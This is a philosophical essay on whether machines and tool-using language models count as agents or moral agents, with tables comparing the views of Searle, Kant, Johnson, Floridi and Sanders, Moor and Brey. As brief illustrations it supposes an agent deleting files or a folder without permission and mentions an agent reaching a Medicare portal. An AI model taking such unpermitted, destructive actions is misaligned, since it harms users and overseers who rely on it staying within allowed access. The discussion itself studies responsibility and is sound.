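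The fallacy is easy to commit with language models. If someone says that a model's parameters decided to delete a folder, we can object that the parameters did nothing until the harness ran them on a text. But this objection doesn't apply to the claim that the whole system decided. To reject that claim, Bennett and Hacker would need to add that the whole system isn't enough like a living being, and Wittgenstein's remark doesn't specify how much likeness is enough. Dennett, replying to their book, thought that even the parts of a brain can have something like beliefs in a weaker sense, and that scientists had found it useful to say so.

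Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that it is also an error to consider a machine apart from the people who make and use it. In her example, a landmine kills a child years after a war has ended. Nobody intended the death, and nobody else was nearby when the mine went off. But Johnson thinks it is a mistake to call the mine autonomous, because that would treat it like a falling rock. Somebody designed the mine to explode under pressure, and soldiers chose to bury it in that field. She reaches the same conclusion about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and learns the best way to infect them. If its designer and user cannot foresee what it will do, they have taken a risk.

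Johnson also sets out five conditions for an action:

1. The agent has beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. Something outward happens, such as a movement of her body.
3. Her mental states cause it.
4. It has an effect.
5. The effect is on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states. Intending matters most to her because it comes from the agent's freedom. John and Jack may have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her, yet only John picks up the gun. A program with a random element might also act differently from an identical one, but Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether its unpredictability is like human freedom. This seems right, but our not knowing doesn't support her claim that computers can never be moral agents.

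Each of these charges, and the ones made by Searle, Kant and Sarma, combines a claim about a concept with a claim about machines.

| Whose charge | The supposed error | Claim about the concept | Claim about machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Treating an observer-relative property as intrinsic | Nothing is a computation unless someone assigns the 0s and 1s | Computers aren't conscious |
| Kant | Imputing acts to a thing | Only the free author of an act can answer for it | This machine is a thing, not a person |
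| Sarma | Mistaking an instrument for something bound by norms | Being bound by a norm is more than having a strong preference | Systems that optimise have only preferences |
| Bennett and Hacker | Ascribing to a part what belongs to a whole living being | Only the whole being thinks or decides | The machine isn't enough like a living being |
| Johnson | Detaching an artefact from its human setting | An action needs an intending that comes from freedom | Computers have no such intendings |

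The mereological fallacy is the clearest category mistake in the table, though only people who attribute decisions to a component commit it. Kant's charge also describes a category mistake once we agree that a machine is a thing, but we would first have to find out whether it has the capacities of a person. If Searle is right about computation, calling it an intrinsic property is a category mistake too. His claim that computers have no agency, however, depends on whether they are conscious, which is a question of fact. Sarma's charge is mostly a factual claim about what optimisation can produce.

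Johnson's complaint about detaching machines from their setting isn't really a charge of category error, because isolating something from its setting is not always a mistake. A loan officer's decisions depend on her bank, its customers and the law, and we can still ask what she did. Isolation becomes a mistake when it hides something we need to know, such as who buried a landmine. Brey reports that in 2004 Johnson and Thomas Powers called artefacts moral agents, for what they described as practical reasons, while insisting that an artefact acts only together with its designer and user. By 2006 Johnson had withdrawn the word "agent" but kept nearly the same account of how artefacts work.

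### Floridi and Sanders on agents without minds

The main reply to the charge is that "agent" also has a legitimate sense that doesn't require a mind. Chemists, for example, speak of cleaning agents without being accused of a category mistake. It is harder to say whether *moral* agency can have such a sense too.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue that it can. They begin from what they call a level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to take into account. At a given level, a system is an agent if it has three abilities:

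- Interactivity: it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An early learning machine shows why the level matters. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie, whose work Floridi and Sanders cite, built a machine out of about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads for the possible moves. Michie drew a bead at random to choose the machine's move, removed beads after a loss and added some after a win. The machine's rules stay the same during a single game, but its play improves over many games. Someone who sees only the moves will therefore say that its rules have changed, while someone who can also see the beads will see that it followed the same simple procedure throughout.

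The three test cases depend on the level in the same way.

| System | What the observer takes into account | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The room temperature and the heating | Yes | No | No |
| Credit-scoring model | A single application | Yes | No | No |
| Credit-scoring model | Years of applications, with software that retrains the model every month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
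| Tool-using language model | One long task, as the user sees it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool-using language model | The parameters, the harness and the growing text | Yes | No | No |

The user sees the language model carry on without new instructions and try something else when a step fails. Its developers can see that every pass through the model follows an input from the surrounding software, and that the parameters never change. A simple thermostat rightly fails the test for agency. But some thermostats learn when a family gets up and turn the heating on beforehand, and by the same test the family would have to count one of these as an agent.

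Floridi and Sanders get from agents to moral agents by adding a threshold on something the observer can measure. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if any of them violates it. If the threshold for a tool-using model is that it deletes no files without permission, a model that broke this rule once in a million tasks would be evil. If we set a similar threshold for people, such as never telling a lie, hardly anyone would be good. If the threshold for a learning thermostat is that the bedroom never falls below 16 degrees, a thermostat that let the room get colder because of a faulty sensor would be evil.

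These conclusions are less absurd than they sound, because Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable, in their sense, if it is a source of good or evil, and people may then respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Responsibility requires intentions and an understanding of what one is doing, and they don't claim that machines have these. So when they call a program accountable for some harm, they mean that it did the harm and that someone should do something about it, which few of their critics would dispute. They don't mean that the program owes anybody a justification or that it would be fair to resent it.

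The more serious objection is to the choice of level. It would be odd if a company could make its program more of an agent by hiding the code. Johnson argues that levels that leave out designers and users may be useful for other purposes but are irrelevant to moral agency. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents. It also asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

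Floridi and Sanders could reply that whether a person counts as an agent also depends on the level of description, since someone who could see every neuron might find only fixed rules. This is a fair reply to the claim that machines are *really* just mechanisms. But we describe people at the level of their beliefs and intentions because we talk to them at that level and expect them to answer. We would need a similar reason for choosing a level at which a program counts as a moral agent.

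### Degrees of ethical agency

James Moor avoided some of these problems by distinguishing four types of ethical agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006):

- Ethical-impact agents are machines whose use has good or bad effects. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in camel races in Qatar.
- Implicit ethical agents are machines whose designers built them to avoid bad outcomes, such as a cash machine that gives out the right amount or an autopilot.
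- Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and use them to work out what to do.
- Full ethical agents can also justify their judgements, and have consciousness, intentionality and free will. The ordinary example is an adult human.

The thermostat is at most an ethical-impact agent, unless its designer gave it a setting that stops the house from freezing, which would make it an implicit ethical agent. The credit-scoring model is an ethical-impact agent, and becomes an implicit one if engineers constrain it to treat groups of applicants fairly. There would be a good case for calling a language model an explicit ethical agent if its harness tested each maxim with a logic like Olson's. Only a full ethical agent is a moral agent in the classical sense, so applying Moor's other labels to machines is not a category mistake. One could still object that a robot camel jockey is an "agent"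 only in name.

Floridi later applied the thinner sense to language models in *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2023), arguing that they can complete tasks without the intelligence that people need to complete them. A dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what a plate is, and a language model can write a letter of condolence without any sympathy. This position is more modest than the one in the 2004 article, because being able to do something well is not a moral status.

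The claim about intelligence is harder to accept than the claim about agency. A model that solves a problem by working through intermediate steps does at least part of what we mean by solving it intelligently. But the thinner sense of "agent" doesn't depend on this, and someone could accept that language models are intelligent but deny that they are answerable for anything.

### Whether the thinner sense does harm

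The word "agent" has a legitimate engineering sense and a legitimate moral one, but moving from one to the other can mislead people. Someone who argues that a tool-using language model is an agent, and must therefore be answerable for what it does, is equivocating between the two senses rather than making a category mistake. Few people would state the argument so plainly, but a reader of a news story about what "the agent" did may draw the conclusion without noticing the shift.

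Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, examine the models of Floridi, Johnson and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that technology helps to shape moral decisions. An ultrasound scan, for example, can confront parents with a choice about a pregnancy that they would not otherwise face. Fritz and colleagues argue that we should reserve "moral agent" and "moral agency" for human beings. Their main worry is that we would end up with moral agents whom nobody can hold responsible. Johnson would agree about "moral agent", but she still attributes intentionality to computers and treats them as components of moral action.

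Brey accepts that we should judge concepts by their usefulness, but argues that widening the word "agent" would hide a distinction we need, between things we can only redesign and beings we can also persuade. He prefers to call a machine a "moral factor", meaning anything that influences a moral outcome. A speed bump is one because it makes drivers slow down, and so is a pothole that has the same effect by accident. Brey writes that it is false, rather than meaningless, to say that a car slowed down because the speed bump intended it to. He also thinks that some future robots may be capable of moral deliberation.

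Language models complicate Brey's distinction. He wrote in 2014 that we can interact only physically with things that can't deliberate. But a user can get a language model to change course by explaining in words why its plan is bad. Even if the model isn't responding to her reasons as reasons, she isn't dealing with it only physically, as she would with a pothole. The term "moral factor" covers both the model and the pothole.

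Regulation is a more practical reason to be careful about calling machines agents. *Mind The Gap* compares the definitions in eleven official and industry documents. Guidance from New South Wales describes AI agents that remember past actions and learn from them, although a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed. The European Union's data protection supervisor warns that agentic AI might decide for itself to use personal data in new ways. *Mind The Gap* objects that such a system can use only the data its developers let it access. It recommends that the law focus on what developers control, such as a system's instructions and access permissions.

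This is good advice whether or not the system decides anything. If OpenAI's agent had been unable to reach the Medicare portal, its intentions would hardly have mattered. But *Mind The Gap* shows how hard the vocabulary is to avoid. It defines an agentic system as one that pursues goals by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", which sounds a lot like the definitions it criticises. It also says that defining agentic AI as a group of cooperating agents is "a categorical error". That definition may be wrong, but only because it is too narrow.

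Fourie's separation of legal from moral agency is the best defence of the thinner usage. If lawyers could call something an agent only when it was a moral agent, they would have no way to describe programs that make purchases or sign contracts, because the standard for moral agency is so high. Lawyers already make similar distinctions when they treat a newborn as a legal person who has rights but can't make a contract. Fourie also reports Velasquez's point that the law can treat something as if it had intentions without anyone believing that it does. He calls it unlikely that any present technology qualifies as a *moral* agent, so he takes the claim to be meaningful but probably false.

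Experiments could partly answer how much harm the word "agent" does. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* claims that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and use them. The study by Lima and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because people who read about more serious harm blamed the designers and users more. But that study wasn't designed to test the effect of the word. Researchers could give two groups the same story, with "the agent decided to delete the files" in one version and "the program deleted the files" in the other, and compare how much each group blamed the company.
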